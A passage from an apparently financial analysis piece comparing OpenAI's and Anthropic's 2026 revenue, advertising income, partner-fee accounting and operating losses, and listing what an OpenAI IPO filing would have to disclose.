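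The market research service AdClarity estimated that advertisers spent $70.7 million on ChatGPT ads in October, according to iProUP. That is about $830 million at an annual rate, less than the $1 billion OpenAI had announced in August. iProUP cautioned that the estimate does not represent OpenAI's worldwide revenue, and OpenAI was selling ads in 89 markets.

OpenAI had projected $2.5 billion of advertising revenue for 2026. eMarketer's *OpenAI’s $1 billion ad run rate* quoted its analyst Nate Elliott, who thought the target "all but impossible" to meet if the company had only just reached a $1 billion run rate eight months into the year. The later figures support him. If ad sales climbed steadily from zero in February to a $1 billion pace at the end of August and a $2 billion pace in late November, and then held the Cyber Monday pace through December, revenue for the year would total about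 $0.9 billion. The $3 billion run rate therefore does not mean that OpenAI beat its target.

Ads are still a small part of OpenAI's revenue, at $2 billion annualized, or 4% of the total. Because they grew while the total stayed flat, other revenue may have fallen slightly in the autumn, but the total of "about $50 billion" is too imprecise to be sure.

### Comparison with Anthropic

Anthropic reported third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion in the public filing for its stock market listing, 70% more than OpenAI's $10 billion. The evidence for OpenAI's figure is weaker because it comes from a presentation to investors.

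Part of the gap arises because Anthropic reports revenue before subtracting cloud partners' fees. According to the Reuters analysis that KSL carried, sales through these partners made up half of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and the partners kept about 16% of those sales. If the same proportions held in 2026, the fees equaled about 8% of Anthropic's revenue, and the table subtracts that amount. The table's first-quarter figure for Anthropic is estimated from the company's reported second-quarter growth of 144%.

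| Quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic as reported | Anthropic without partners' fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $5.7 billion | $4.7 billion | $4.3 billion |
| Second | $6.7 billion | $11.5 billion | $10.6 billion |
| Third | $10 billion | $17 billion | $15.6 billion |

After the adjustment, Anthropic's third-quarter revenue is still 56% higher than OpenAI's. Partners' fees explain about $1.4 billion of the $7 billion gap. Even if Anthropic had made every sale through a partner, its revenue without fees would have been $14.2 billion. Anthropic also still overtakes OpenAI in the second quarter.

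The alternative is to add partner sales to OpenAI's revenue, to match Anthropic's method. This compares what customers spend on each company's models, including money that OpenAI never receives. If $70 billion was a sound estimate of OpenAI's September run rate on that basis, its third-quarter revenue would have been about $14 billion, and Anthropic would have been only about 20% ahead. Subtracting fees from Anthropic's revenue is more useful for judging whether a company can pay its bills, because it compares what the companies have left to pay their own costs. It also does not depend on the disputed $70 billion.

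The two companies grew at about the same rate in the third quarter, 47% for Anthropic and nearly 50% for OpenAI. Anthropic's run rates match its quarterly revenue less closely than OpenAI's do. Reuters reported that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion in July and was on course for $100 billion by the end of the year. But Anthropic's third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is $68 billion, so either growth was slow after July or the July figure was too high.

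Operating losses are easier to compare than revenue, because gross reporting adds the same amount to revenue and costs, which leaves the loss unchanged. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter and OpenAI lost $13.5 billion, about 24 times as much. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin was 15% and OpenAI's was minus 109%. Each company chooses what to leave out of its adjusted figure, so the unadjusted losses are the safer comparison.

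### What a listing would make public

Friar told employees in August that OpenAI was aiming for a listing by 2027, and described it as "a milestone, another fundraise", according to Sacra. In September, Altman ruled out a listing in 2026. The draft filing that OpenAI submitted in June is not yet public. Under American securities rules, a company must publish its filing at least 15 days before it begins formally presenting the offering to investors.

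A filing would answer many of the questions that leaks have left open.

| Question | What OpenAI would have to publish |
|---|---|
| How much does it earn and lose? | audited results for three years, plus recent quarters |
| Does it report partner sales gross or net? | its accounting policy and the main judgments behind it |
| What does the adjusted loss leave out? | a reconciliation with the loss under accounting rules |
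| Does it depend on a few customers? | the revenue from any customer that supplies 10% or more |
| How much does it pay investors that are also suppliers? | transactions with large shareholders |
| How firm are its computing contracts? | purchase commitments and major contracts, with some terms removed |

If OpenAI listed after about mid-February 2027, its audited results would have to include 2026. They would show whether revenue reached $35 billion and how much Microsoft and other partners contributed.

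OpenAI would not have to report a run rate, though the SEC would expect the company to explain any it did report. OpenAI would have to divide its revenue into categories, but it could choose them, so the filing might not separate ChatGPT subscriptions from the API or show advertising revenue. It also would not have to publish forecasts, such as the $70 billion forecast for the end of 2026 that it gave investors.
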